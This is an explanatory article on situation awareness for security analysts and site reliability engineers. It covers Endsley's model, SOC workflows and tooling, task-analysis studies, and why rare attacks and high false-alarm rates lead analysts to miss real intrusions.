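# Cyber situation awareness in security operations centers and software incident response

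## What is situation awareness, and why study it in people who supervise software?

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's grasp of what is happening in a changing system, what it means and what will happen next. The idea comes from aviation, where a pilot has to keep track of the aircraft, the weather and other traffic while the autopilot does much of the flying. Researchers have since applied it to air traffic control, nuclear power plants and anesthesiology, and from about 2005 to computer security. Security analysts watch an organization's computers for attacks. Site reliability engineers (SREs) keep a running software service available. Both groups supervise large, mostly automated systems. When the software cannot handle a problem, they have to work out what is happening before they can respond effectively.

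Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, published the standard definition of situation awareness in 1988 and built a full model around it in 1995. The definition has three parts, which she treats as ascending levels: perceiving the "elements in the environment" across a given area and period, understanding what they mean, and projecting what state they will soon be in. Security researchers have adopted it almost unchanged. *Contemporary Issues and Challenges to Enable Cyber Situational Awareness for Network Security* (Husák, Jirsík and Yang, 2020) simply replaces "environment" with "cyber environment".

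To see how the levels differ, suppose a company's login service normally records 200 failed logins an hour, but at two in the morning the count climbs to 9,000.

- **Perception** is taking in the relevant facts: the count, when the rise began, which accounts and network addresses it involves, and whether any attempt succeeded. At this level the analyst has not yet interpreted anything.
- **Comprehension** is putting those facts together. If the attempts touch thousands of accounts, with two or three tries on each, someone is probably guessing common passwords. If they all come from one internal server and one account, a scheduled job is probably retrying with an expired password.
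- **Projection** is seeing where this leads. In the first case a guess will sooner or later succeed, and the intruder will start reading mail or trying other machines. In the second, the login service will lock the account and tonight's backup will not run.

A mistake at the first level carries through to the others. Husák and colleagues cite a study of pilots in which 76 percent of SA errors could have come from problems in perceiving relevant information, because either a sensor failed or the pilot did not take in what it showed. Analysts' errors may well have a different mix of causes. Expertise matters more at the second level. Husák and colleagues write that a novice and an experienced operator can perceive the same data, but the novice misreads it or does not know where to look next.

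Endsley uses the term SA only for the state of knowledge and calls the work of acquiring it situation assessment. When the analyst searches the logs for successful logins, she is assessing the situation, and what she knows at a quarter past two is her awareness. Her searches change what she knows, and what she already believes guides what she searches for next. Other theorists give the process more weight and disagree with Endsley about where awareness resides, which matters a good deal for teams.

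Awareness is also separate from decision-making and performance. The analyst may understand the attack perfectly and still choose a bad remedy, such as locking every account in the company during a product launch. Or she may mistake the attack for a broken backup job, reset the password that the intruder had just guessed, and stop the attack by luck. A good outcome is weak evidence of good awareness, so researchers have had to develop ways to measure awareness directly.

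### The security operations center

A security operations center (SOC) is the team and tools an organization uses to watch its systems for attacks and respond to them. Vielberth, Böhm and colleagues (2020), in *Security Operations Center*, reviewed 158 papers and found that some researchers use the term for a unit that only monitors the network, while others include incident management and gathering intelligence about attackers. They also cite an industry report that found organizations in 2018 took an average of 196 days to detect a breach and another 69 to contain it.

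Detection starts with software. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analyzing them for signs of possible incidents. Network sensors examine traffic, usually at a boundary such as a firewall. Host agents run on a single machine and check its logs, running programs and changed files. Each kind picks up events that the other misses, so most organizations need both. A user who breaks a rule by accident, for example by mistyping an address and trying to connect to the wrong system, can set off the same software as an attacker.

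A central security information and event management (SIEM) system collects events from these sensors and logs from servers and applications. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes how it works. The SIEM first has to convert the logs to one format and reconcile their time zones. Products label the same field differently, for example as "src_ip" or "sourceAddress". The SIEM then compares activity with a baseline of normal business and applies rules that connect events from different sources. When the data match a rule or depart from a pattern, it raises an automated notice called an alert. In the login example, a rule might add up failed attempts across all servers and raise an alert when a success follows a long run of failures. Analysts get the results as alerts, reports and dashboards, and can query the logs directly.

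Analysts can miss an attack when their organization doesn't collect logs from every machine. The Centre gives the example of an organization that forwards logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that hold user accounts and check passwords. An attacker guessing passwords on the other two would cause no rise on the dashboard.

Some SOCs also automate part of the response, using a platform for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR). The platform follows playbooks, which are predefined sets of actions for a given kind of event. A playbook might quarantine a machine, block its traffic and revoke the user's credentials. This automation lets defenders keep pace with attackers who have automated their attacks, but a badly configured playbook can treat ordinary behavior as an attack and cut off a service that people are using. The Australian Cyber Security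 Centre considers such platforms unsuitable for organizations without an experienced security team, and expects that they will never replace human responders.

Those humans usually work in tiers. As Vielberth and colleagues describe them, tier 1 analysts triage alerts by discarding false positives and deciding which of the rest to investigate, and in what order. They pass what they cannot resolve to tier 2, the incident responders, who establish how far an attack has spread and plan how to contain it. Tier 3 analysts, or threat hunters, handle major incidents and look for intrusions and weaknesses that no alert has flagged. In a small SOC, a few people do all of this. In a large one, a tier 2 analyst starts from someone else's understanding of the situation, which may have gaps.

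### The site reliability engineer

SREs deal mostly with unintended failures. They judge a service against a service level objective, a target for the share of requests it should answer correctly, or quickly enough, over a given period. A target of 99.9 percent over thirty days allows about 43 minutes of complete outage. Monitoring software gathers telemetry, which consists of the logs, metrics and traces that people use to observe a software system. A trace records one request's path through the system. The software pages an engineer when the telemetry indicates that the service is at risk of missing its target.

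The engineer who gets the page is on call, which *Being On-Call*, from O'Reilly, explains as being available during both working and nonworking hours. Google's *On-Call* describes the job as diagnosing, mitigating, fixing or escalating incidents. A person does this work because most of Google's SRE teams have not yet fully automated their operational tasks.

A serious outage needs more than one engineer, and somebody has to keep track of the overall situation. Google's *Managing Incidents* gives this role to an incident commander, who assigns the work and keeps a live document of the incident's current state. An operations lead works on the system, and only the operations team may change it. Another person handles communication. A planner handles longer-term matters, such as recording how the system has departed from its normal configuration so that the team can undo the changes afterwards.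 The author's team declares an incident as soon as it has to bring in a second team, customers can see the outage, or an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved the problem.

The chapter uses a fictional outage to make its case. Mary, the on-call engineer, watches three of five datacenters fail one after another. From the logs, she suspects a recently updated module, so she goes back to the previous release, which does not help. Meanwhile her colleague Malcolm, who she does not know is involved, deploys a small change of his own, and the remaining servers restart and fail. The story is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that Mary also needed to perceive what her colleagues were doing, which a definition built around one person and an environment can hide.

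### Supervising automation

Software does most of the work of defending or running the system, and the analyst and the SRE supervise it. Human-factors researchers have studied this arrangement for decades as supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that a computer otherwise controls, and gives power plants, propulsion systems, aircraft and military command centers as examples. Sheridan's later work *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into six functions, and all six have counterparts in software.

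| Function | In a SOC | In an SRE team |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choose which systems and threats to cover | Set service targets |
| Programming | Write detection rules and playbooks | Configure automatic restarts, scaling and alerts |
| Monitoring | Follow the alert queue and dashboards | Follow service metrics and answer pages |
| Diagnosing | Decide whether the failed logins are an attack | Find out why a datacenter has stopped serving |
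| Intervening | Isolate a machine or disable an account | Undo a release or redirect traffic |
| Learning | Retune rules after false alarms | Write a review of the outage |

Supervisory control describes some teams better than others. In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes a control loop by sensing, acting and sensing again, and the human adjusts it from time to time. A service that restarts its own failed servers fits that definition, but a SOC that has a SIEM and no automated response does not, because the software senses and a person acts. Such a SOC comes closer to a second form that Sheridan and Hennessy also allow, in which the computer processes data for display and turns the operator's commands into detailed actions.

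The comparison matters because automation changes the skills people need. According to *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, automation in airliners changed the crew's workload rather than removing it. Crews who once had too much to do now needed the discipline and thought to oversee automated functions. Kitchen Soap (2013), a blog on web operations, introduced people who run websites to some thirty years of this research and urged them to design automation that complements human adaptability instead of merely replacing it. Google's *AI in SRE* expects the shift to continue, with human expertise moving from manual operations to governing architecture, and warns that an AI agent's mistake in a live system can spread much faster than a person's.

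### How software differs from a cockpit or a plant

Findings from aviation do not automatically transfer to software. The most basic reason is that people can see a software system only through telemetry. Husák and colleagues compare a network with a battlefield, where a soldier who distrusts a sensor can sometimes go and look. A network analyst can only check other sensors, each a complex system that can fail or that an attacker can deceive. Nuclear plant operators also work largely from instruments, but the laws of physics limit what a plant can do, so an operator who knows them can often tell that a reading must be wrong. Software has few such limits, and events in it unfold orders of magnitude faster than in a physical conflict.

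Software also changes constantly. An aircraft keeps the same engines throughout a flight, whereas many companies release new code or change a configuration several times a day. Even a good engineer's mental model of the system goes out of date, so "what changed recently?" is a natural first question, as it was for Mary. Detection has the same problem, and the Australian guidance calls for continuous retuning of a SIEM because the systems, the platform and the threats keep changing. Some major outages also happen without any single component failing, and Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) devote a chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* to safety engineering for them.

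The boundaries of a software service are less clear to the engineer supervising it than an aircraft's are to its pilot. A modern service may run on one company's cloud, check passwords through another's and depend on code that strangers maintain, and the engineer on call has telemetry for only some of it. Husák and colleagues note that services were once tied to a particular physical server and that cloud computing has loosened that tie. Researchers usually default to the network's physical location as the boundary of the situation, though the causes of a problem may well lie outside it.

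The last difference applies mainly to security. Unlike the weather a pilot faces, an intruder tries to avoid detection and can choose the time, place and tools of the attack. Some intruders delete or alter logs. Others avoid malicious software and use the administrative tools already on the machine, a technique known as living off the land, so that each step resembles ordinary maintenance. Radack adds that attackers often target the detection systems. When data is missing in an SRE's work, something has usually broken, but in security work an intruder may have removed it.

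### From aviation to cyber SA

Husák and colleagues trace the idea to the First World War and the German fighter pilot Oswald Boelcke, who saw the value of becoming aware of the enemy before the enemy became aware of him. It drew little academic attention until the late 1980s. By then crews could not always keep track of what cockpit automation was doing, and researchers began to distinguish the operator's understanding of the system from its actual state. Endsley's full model and a rival account by Smith and Hancock both appeared in 1995, and Bedny and Meister added a third in 1999. Critics objected that awareness was too subjective to measure, and objective tests soon followed.

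Research on cyber SA, meaning SA about computer networks and the threats to them, accelerated from about 2005, when researchers began to analyze the tasks of working security analysts. Publications increased over the following decade, but researchers did not agree on one meaning for the term. Husák and colleagues hold that computers and programs are part of the situation but that only people can be aware of it. Vielberth and colleagues write of the SOC as a whole creating situational awareness, and other authors use the phrase for the output of a tool. A 2014 survey by Franke and Brynielsson found that most of the literature dealt with designing systems for cyber SA and with detecting and analyzing attacks. Only scattered papers examined workflows, where one would expect to learn what analysts know and when they know it.

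## What does a security analyst need to know?

Endsley defined situation awareness in terms of "elements in the environment" and left researchers in each field to establish what those elements are. For a pilot, they include altitude, airspeed, fuel and nearby aircraft. They are harder to list for a security analyst, because a large network produces far more data than anyone can read, and a detail that means nothing one day can explain an attack the next. The usual way to identify them is a cognitive task analysis, in which researchers interview and observe experienced people to learn what they decide and what they need to know to decide it. Few such studies of security analysts exist, because SOCs do not readily let outsiders in and a good study takes a lot of experts' time.

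### From raw data to an incident

For *Achieving cyber defense situational awareness*, D'Amico, Whitley and colleagues (2005) interviewed and observed 41 analysts in seven organizations within the US Department of Defense and industry. They mapped the analysts' workflows, listed their goals, decisions, required knowledge and obstacles in tables, and discussed how analysts progress through three stages of awareness. D'Amico and Whitley's later chapter, *The Real Work of Computer Network Defense Analysts*, describes how analysts turn raw data into incidents. It appears in a workshop volume with a preface by Goodall (2008).

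Each stage of detection and analysis leaves far less material to examine. If the computers on a company's network make 50 million connections in a day, detection software might flag 3,000 of them, an analyst might find 60 of those suspicious, and the team might confirm one incident.

Raw data are network packets, summaries of connections and the logs of individual machines. Nobody could read them all, so software filters them first. What it flags is called "interesting activity" and consists mostly of alerts. At this stage, the analyst doesn't see anything that no sensor recorded or no rule matched. An alert about one connection also doesn't show the ordinary connections that the same machine made that morning, which she may need to judge whether this one is odd.

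Next she triages the alerts, and the ones she doesn't dismiss are treated as suspicious activity. Many alerts are false alarms, so she has to work quickly and dismisses any that look harmless on their own. One failed login on each of forty servers could be forty typing errors or a single intruder, and an analyst who closes the alerts one at a time will probably never consider the intruder. If she doesn't write down why she closed an alert, the next person to see a similar one has to investigate it from scratch.

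Suspicious activity becomes an event when an analyst groups related pieces of it and judges the result worth reporting. She draws on more sources than in triage and looks back over a longer period. Grouping makes the activity easier to understand, but the event includes only what she decides belongs together.

An event becomes an incident when an analyst confirms it and files a formal report. The report goes to the people who will contain the damage, assess its effect on the organization, study the attacker and analyze any malicious code. They receive her conclusion and the evidence she selected, often without her doubts or the explanations she rejected. Some organizations then group incidents that seem to come from the same adversary.

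The stages come from D'Amico and Whitley, but the losses are an inference from how filtering and grouping work. These losses are not necessarily permanent, because an analyst can go back to the raw data for as long as the organization keeps it. She therefore also needs to know which logs exist and when they expire.

D'Amico and Whitley identified six analysis roles that accounted for all the mental work they found. Triage analysis and escalation analysis, the closer investigation that follows triage, move the data up through these stages. Incident response and forensic analysis come after the report. Threat analysis uses intelligence from many sources to work out who is behind an attack and what they want. The roles do not match job titles exactly, and one person may fill several. Each role needs different knowledge. Someone doing triage has to know what normal traffic looks like on their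 network, while a threat analyst needs to know how a particular group of attackers has behaved elsewhere.

The remaining role, correlation analysis, is the hardest to specify. The analyst searches current and older data for patterns and trends, often without knowing what she is looking for. D'Amico, Goodall and colleagues, in *Visual Discovery in Computer Network Defense*, mention patterns in the times of suspicious activity and in its source and destination addresses and ports. When an analyst finds a pattern she can't explain, she forms a hypothesis about what an attacker might be doing and looks for evidence for or against it. What she needs to know next depends on what she has just found, so any list of required information drawn up beforehand will have gaps for this role.

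For *A multi-phase network situational awareness cognitive task analysis* (2010), Erbacher, Frincke and colleagues interviewed managers as well as analysts at a US national laboratory. Their task-flow diagram includes assessment, detailed assessment, response and audit, plus a "big picture" task that connects attacks on one network with events elsewhere. Goodall and colleagues (2009) studied intrusion detection as a mixture of individual and collaborative work, which suggests that analysts, like Mary in Google's fictional outage, need to know what their colleagues are doing.

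Forty-one analysts is a large group for this kind of research, and SOC analysts still follow roughly the same path from data to incident. The details are dated, because few companies ran their main systems in someone else's cloud in 2005, and analysts today have to check sources that hardly existed then. D'Amico's team also wanted to know how visual displays could help analysts, and her company later used the results to build a visualization tool, VIAssist. A team with a different product in mind might have asked about different obstacles.

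### Starting from goals instead of data

Following the data shows what analysts do with the information they already get, but it is less good at revealing what they lack. Goal-directed task analysis, an interview method that Endsley and her colleagues developed, starts with what the person is trying to achieve.

1. The researcher chooses one role and interviews people with experience of it, usually one at a time. She asks what they are trying to achieve and steers them away from describing their tools. "Check the firewall log" is a task. "Find out whether the intruder has reached the payroll server" is a goal.
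2. She arranges the answers in a hierarchy, with one overall goal at the top, a few major goals under it and subgoals under those. The hierarchy is not a timeline, because an analyst may have to switch from one goal to another at any moment.
3. For each subgoal she writes down the decisions it involves, as questions. For the payroll goal, one might be "Should we take the server offline?"
4. For each decision she asks what the person would ideally want to know, whether or not any current tool provides it. The answers are the SA requirements, and she sorts them into perception, comprehension and projection.
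5. She takes the draft back to the experts, and preferably to some she hasn't interviewed, who correct it and fill in what is missing. This can take several rounds.

The method lists only information that changes with the situation. Analysts also need to know how network protocols work and what the company's rules are, but they learn this in training, so it is left off the list.

Sorting the requirements by level is useful because displays tend to be strongest at the first level. A screen may show an analyst the number of failed logins, their source addresses and the version of every program on the server, but leave her to work out whether the intruder can get any further. A designer who has the list of requirements can see that the screen leaves out what the analyst most wants to know. Researchers can also turn the requirements into questions for testing people's awareness.

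Ofte (2024), in *The awareness of operators*, conducted the first goal-directed task analysis in a SOC for critical infrastructure, meaning services such as electricity that a whole society depends on. He held unstructured and semi-structured interviews with operators and their leaders, reviewed documents and incident reports, and watched the operators at work, including during real incidents. An earlier literature review, *Understanding Situation Awareness in SOCs, A Systematic Literature Review* (2022), had argued that more needed to be learned about awareness in SOCs because human error there can do serious harm. Ofte thought a lack of in-depth studies had held the field back.

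From this material he built a hierarchy of the operators' goals, an overview of the decisions they make during escalated incidents, and a set of SA requirements showing what they need to know for each decision. Escalated incidents have already passed triage, so the decisions are mostly about what is happening and how to respond, and much less about whether an alert deserves attention. He describes the overview and the requirements as complete, which is a strong claim for a method that depends on what people think to mention, though he could check it against the observation and the incident reports. It is uncertain how well the results apply to a bank or a software company, because an operator who protects a power grid has to weigh physical consequences that most analysts never face.

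Ofte also compared network incidents with security incidents and found that operators prioritize their goals and use information differently in the two. A simple case suggests why. Suppose a control center loses contact with an electrical substation. If a cable has failed, the operator wants to restore the link, and the quickest safe repair is usually the best one. If an intruder has cut the link, a quick repair might reconnect the intruder or destroy evidence of how they got in, so the operator first wants to know how far they have spread. A list of recent configuration changes is useful either way, because it may show the mistake that caused the outage or changes the intruder made.

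At the start, the operator often doesn't know what kind of incident she is facing. A display designed for network faults could encourage her to treat an attack as a fault by showing her information about repairs. Ofte uses the contrast between faults and attacks to discuss which parts of gaining awareness an organization might automate and which would benefit from a different model of SA. The contrast also suggests that a SOC analyst dealing with a network fault has needs close to those of an SRE.

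All of these studies rely to some extent on people being able to explain how they think. In many SOCs, what an analyst looks up depends mainly on tacit knowledge and personal background, which she may not be able to put into words. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) investigated this directly in a real SOC. If operators can't say why they closed an alert, an interviewer will tend to collect the official procedure or a tidy explanation the operators came up with afterwards.

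Researchers have several imperfect ways to study how analysts reason. They can ask analysts to think aloud while working on a case, but this may change how the analysts work, and it misses whatever they don't put into words. In studies of medical diagnosis, an interviewer can supply test results when the doctor asks for them, but this works badly in security because a search of the logs can return almost anything. Researchers can also have analysts type in each hypothesis as they form it, while software records what they looked at and what they found. This shows which observation prompted which idea. However, analysts have to stop to write each hypothesis down, so they probably leave out their quickest judgments.

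### An analyst's awareness and a tool's output

In *A task analysis toward characterizing cyber-cognitive situation awareness*, Gutzwiller, Hunt and Lange (2016) introduced "cyber-cognitive situation awareness" as a separate term for the human analyst's awareness. Many researchers had been using "cyber SA" for the output of data fusion, in which software combines reports from many sensors into one account of the network. Gutzwiller, Hunt and Lange began to describe the human part through a task analysis of cyber defense analysts. They argued that defending a network requires people and machines to make decisions together while priorities keep shifting, and that the quality of those decisions depends on the human defender's awareness.

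A fusion tool can correctly identify an attack while the analyst is looking at a different screen. She can also understand an attack that the tool has missed, perhaps because a colleague called to say that his computer was behaving strangely. Someone who tests only the tool would count the first case as a success and the second as a failure, although the organization is better off in the second. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of the factors that influence incident response, similarly separates the technical work of collecting data, fusing it and delivering it to the operator from the cognitive work of making sense of it. *SoK* covers the cognitive side and selects the studies it reviews accordingly.

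The fullest statement of the tool-centered view is an older work, *Cyber SA* (Barford, Dacier and colleagues, 2010), the opening chapter of a book on the subject. It lists seven things that awareness for cyber defense has to include and assigns each to one of three phases, which correspond roughly to Endsley's levels. The questions in the table apply the list to a case where someone is guessing passwords on a company's login service.

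| What awareness has to cover | Phase | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| The current situation | Recognition | Is this an attack, of what type, and from where? |
| The impact of the attack | Comprehension | Which accounts has the attacker opened, and what can he do with them? |
| How the situation evolves | Projection | Is he moving on to other services? |
| The adversary's behavior | Comprehension | What is he after? |
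| Why and how the situation arose | Comprehension | What allowed him to get in? |
| The quality of the information | Recognition | Are the logs accurate, complete and recent? |
| Plausible futures | Recognition | Which next steps are open to him? |

The list is good, and its sixth item is particularly valuable because a dashboard may show no alerts only because some logs are missing. An interviewer could easily ask experts what they want to know about an attack and forget to ask the same about their data.

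Barford and colleagues assign some tasks to unexpected phases. They put the assessment of plausible futures under recognition, whereas Endsley would call it projection. They also count identifying the type of attack as perception, but for Endsley, recognizing that 9,000 failed logins amount to password guessing is already comprehension.

*Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (2026) makes the same shift sixteen years later, describing perception as finding out whether a system is in a malicious or a benign state. It matches alerts to perception, graphs that summarize how events caused one another to comprehension, and predictions to projection. This is a sensible way to organize a screen, but an alert already contains an interpretation made by whoever wrote the rule or trained the model behind it. An analyst who reads "malicious login" has perceived a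 label and may not have seen the underlying data. If the rule is wrong, she has little to correct it with. Showing her a graph doesn't guarantee that she understands the attack either, so a developer's report that a tool provides "comprehension" is more convincing if someone has checked what the analyst understood.

Barford and colleagues write that situation awareness is "gained by a system", normally the one under attack, and they treat human decision-makers as an indispensable part of that system. Their long-term aim is for machines to become aware of their own situation and protect themselves. They admitted that this was a distant prospect in 2010, when people still did the higher-level analysis by hand, slowly and with many errors. Much like Endsley, they don't count planning or choosing a response as part of awareness.

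*Overview of Cyber Situation Awareness*, a chapter by George Tadda and John Salerno, combines Endsley's levels with the JDL model, a US military scheme for fusing data from many sensors. It also proposes metrics for judging how well a system supports a decision-maker's awareness. These make progress easy to measure, because an engineer can run two systems on the same recorded attack and compare their scores without recruiting analysts. However, the scores describe only the information a system provides, so they don't show how much of it a tired analyst would take in.

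The tool-centered researchers knew about this gap. Barford and colleagues write that existing tools were still far from matching analysts' mental models. In the same chapter, Xinming Ou recommends talking to practitioners who must work without automated tools, because people handle vague information more flexibly than machines do. Jason Li notes that researchers use "knowledge" for both what software extracts from data and what experts know, and that nobody had worked out how to connect the two. Somesh Jha and Matt Fredrikson add that users may need to see what a program's conclusion is based on to verify it, as with the "malicious login" label.

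Their approach leaves out the analyst's goals. A fusion system can rank an attack by severity, but severity depends on what the organization is trying to do that day, and people often keep that information in their heads or calendars. The approach also leaves out information that never passes through a sensor, such as a phone call from a colleague or a rumor that another company has been hit.

Because task analysis starts from what experienced analysts think they need, it is weakest on attacks they haven't seen before. It also provides little information about how hard information is to collect, or how certain it is once collected. Barford and colleagues take uncertainty much more seriously. They warn that programs which trace an attacker's possible routes through a network usually treat each step as definite, which can badly mislead an analyst when the underlying data is doubtful. Even a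 good list of requirements doesn't show whether a particular analyst has met them.

The goal-based list is the better starting point for designing a display or training a new analyst because it ties every item to a decision. The tool-centered list is more useful for checking whether an organization's sensors could supply those items.

### An example: the unexplained outbound connection

Suppose an alert shows that a computer in a company's accounts department keeps connecting to an internet address that nobody in the SOC recognizes. It has done so every ten minutes since Tuesday evening, sending about two kilobytes each time. That comes to 144 connections and less than 300 kilobytes a day, far too little to trigger a rule that detects large uploads. Malicious software often contacts its operator at regular intervals like this to get instructions, but many ordinary programs also connect regularly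 to check for updates.

The analyst's overall goal is to keep intruders away from the company's data and machines without stopping its work. Her subgoal is to find out whether the connection is legitimate. The decision is whether to disconnect the computer now, keep watching it, or close the alert.

| Level | What she needs to know | What tools can usually supply |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which program makes the connection, and under whose account. Where it goes, when it began and how much it sends. Whether other computers contact the same address. What changed on this computer on Tuesday. Whether the logs cover the whole period. | Most of this, if the company collects logs from the computer itself as well as from the network. |
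| Comprehension | Whether one innocent explanation fits the program, the timing and the destination together. How sensitive the computer's data and accounts are. How strong the evidence is. | A risk score, the address's reputation and similar alerts from the past. |
| Projection | What an intruder could reach from here in the next hour. What work would stop if she disconnected the computer. Whether that would alert an intruder who is also on other machines. Which evidence will disappear if she waits. | Possible routes through the network, if the company's records of its own systems are up to date. |

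The analyst starts with the program. It runs from the user's own folder, and someone installed it at ten past six on Tuesday, twenty minutes before the first connection. No other computer contacts the address, which has no reputation, good or bad. All of this could be the work of an intruder or of an employee who installed something without asking.

More log searches won't help much, so she calls the accounts department. The manager says he installed a trial version of an invoicing program on Tuesday, after most people had gone home, which gives her an innocent explanation to test. He adds that the computer has to send out the company's payroll by noon tomorrow. This changes her projection, because disconnecting the computer could now delay everyone's pay.

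Attackers also hide malicious code in programs that people install willingly, so the analyst still has to check the manager's story. She asks the vendor which addresses the program uses and compares the file on the computer with the official version. If both match, she closes the alert, records the reason and tells the IT department about the unapproved software. If either doesn't, she disconnects the computer, asks the accounts department to run the payroll from another one, and looks for other places where the manager's password works.

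## Why do analysts miss real attacks among their alerts?

The analyst who traced the invoicing program had already picked out her alert and could spend time on it. On most shifts, the alert would sit in a queue with hundreds or thousands of others, nearly all harmless, and she might never open it. The queue is long mainly because attacks are rare.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a network produces 100,000 events in a day, and 100 of them are part of attacks. A detector catches 99 percent of the attack events and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, so it raises 99 true alerts and 999 false ones. Although the detector classifies 99 percent of all events correctly, about 91 percent of the alerts it gives analysts are false.

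If attacks make up a fraction *p* of events, and the detector flags a fraction *d* of the attacks and a fraction *f* of the harmless events, the share of alerts that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Harmless events outnumber attacks here by 999 to one, so the share of alerts that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate, *f*, than on the detection rate, *d*. Catching every attack would raise that share only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent.

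| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 99 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 99 | 91% |

If only ten events a day belonged to attacks, 1 percent of the original detector's alerts would be real. People who hear that a detector is 99 percent accurate tend to forget how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Layman and Roden (2023) recount in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* that Stefan Axelsson raised this problem for intrusion detection in 2000. He concluded that detectors have to be extraordinarily accurate to be of much use.

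A SOC can lower its false-alarm rate by making its rules stricter, but stricter rules usually catch fewer attacks too. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), one manager said that a SOC could get rid of every false positive but would then miss some real attacks.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, counted the alerts at a US supercomputing center with a nine-person SOC. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the center's network monitoring tool raised 14.4 million alerts, or about 25,000 a day. Software handled 45 percent of them, for example by blocking the address responsible, which left nearly 14,000 a day. Reading those would take about 76 hours even at twenty seconds each, more than nine people could do in eight-hour shifts. Three successful attacks produced 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts, or about one in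 13,000. One of these attacks produced 1,101 alerts, and the other two produced thirteen between them.

That count leaves out alerts from individual machines, and it comes from a network that is partly open to researchers anywhere in the world. Volumes may also have changed a lot since 2022. SOCs rarely publish such data, but Moosmann and colleagues give a small sample from a European SOC in 2025. Their six cases contain nearly 35,000 logged events, which the SOC's software condensed into 24 alerts. A routine Windows connectivity check produced 31,518 of the events, while the two real attacks produced two events each. The researchers chose the cases for variety, so the proportions aren't typical, but a real attack can leave very little in the logs.

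### What SOC staff complain about

The eight analysts and ten managers whom Kokulu and colleagues interviewed complained more often about poor visibility than about false alerts, which academic researchers have generally treated as one of a SOC's worst problems. Among those who answered the question, 71 percent of analysts and 60 percent of managers said they could not see all the devices and connections they were supposed to protect. One manager had no complete list of the machines. Another, who ran a SOC for outside clients, received alerts from devices the SOC had never agreed to cover. A participant at a university had given up on listing every device, since each student brings several, but said this caused no trouble because the SOC could trace the person who had logged in.

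Sixteen of the 18 still described their situation awareness as high. The two who called it poor both managed outsourced SOCs and blamed it on what they couldn't see. Some of the sixteen may well have been right, but analysts can't take into account servers they don't know exist, so a high self-rating is weak evidence that they are seeing everything.

Fifteen of the 18 also said that false positives were not a major issue. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) appears to contradict this. In its survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and only two disagreed, while 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The researchers then interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs, partly to explain the conflict. The 99 percent in the title is one lead analyst's estimate.

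The two groups of researchers asked different questions. False positives can be frequent without being a serious problem, and everyone Kokulu's team interviewed routinely corrected them by hand. Analysts can usually adjust a bad rule, but they may have no power to make another department report its new machines.

The term "false positive" covers both errors by the tool and what one of Alahmadi's interviewees called benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches activity that has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that detects an outdated version of Java will keep raising alerts at a company that knowingly runs old Java programs. An analyst who counts only the tool's errors can therefore call false positives a minor problem, while a colleague who counts every alert that needs no action can call them constant. Yang and colleagues classified at least 49 percent of alerts as benign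 triggers and another 27 percent as failed attacks. They could not explain the remaining 24 percent, even with the SOC's help.

So the findings conflict less than they seem to. Five of Kokulu's interviewees also complained of being flooded with low-quality threat information, which they didn't count as false positives. Because both groups of researchers recruited largely through their own contacts, some of the remaining difference may reflect different workplaces. Neither group counted missed attacks, so their interviews can't show whether false alerts cause analysts to miss real attacks.

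### Rare signals and long watches

Experiments can test this more directly, because the researcher knows which signals are real. Psychologists have found that people detect rare targets less reliably than common ones, a pattern called the prevalence effect. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) looked for this effect in a simulated office job that involved handling 300 emails, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1, 5 or 20 percent) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. Accuracy followed a logarithmic curve, meaning that each halving of the attack rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

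Sawyer and Hancock point out that as automatic filters remove more attacks, the remaining ones become rarer and people become more likely to miss them. Filtering can still help. If a filter removes 95 percent of attacks and people then miss twice as large a share of the rest, a tenth as many get through as before. The experiment tested people doing clerical work, who had other things to attend to, whereas analysts look for attacks on purpose.

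People also get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch for them. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) had 24 volunteers watch a scrolling list of network addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes. They had to press a key within three seconds whenever the newest entry matched one already on the screen. The volunteers were split into four groups of six, which differed in how fast the list moved and how often a match appeared.

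| New entries | Detected when 5% of updates had a match | Detected when 20% of updates had a match |
|---|---|---|
| Every 7.5 seconds | 89% | 89% |
| Every 3.75 seconds | 56% | 77% |

The rarity of attacks seems to have hurt detection only when the list of alerts moved fast, although with so few participants this pattern fell just short of statistical significance. Across all four groups, average detection stayed close to 80 percent for the first half hour and dropped to 69 percent in the last ten minutes.

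Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that a program could have found these matches, but say they meant the task to represent a new kind of attack that no program yet recognizes. The three-second limit is a bigger difference from real work, because an alert in a queue will usually still be there a minute later. The results apply best to someone watching a live display, who should probably take a break within half an hour.

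Layman and Roden's experiment is closer to triage. University volunteers played junior analysts and judged 50 alerts about users who had apparently logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time. Half of the alerts were false for one group and 86 percent for the other, which left the second group seven real attacks to find. The median volunteer caught 83 percent of the real attacks in the first group and 86 percent in the second. The averages were 78 and 69 percent. That difference was not statistically significant, but 51 volunteers may have been too few to show a moderate decline.

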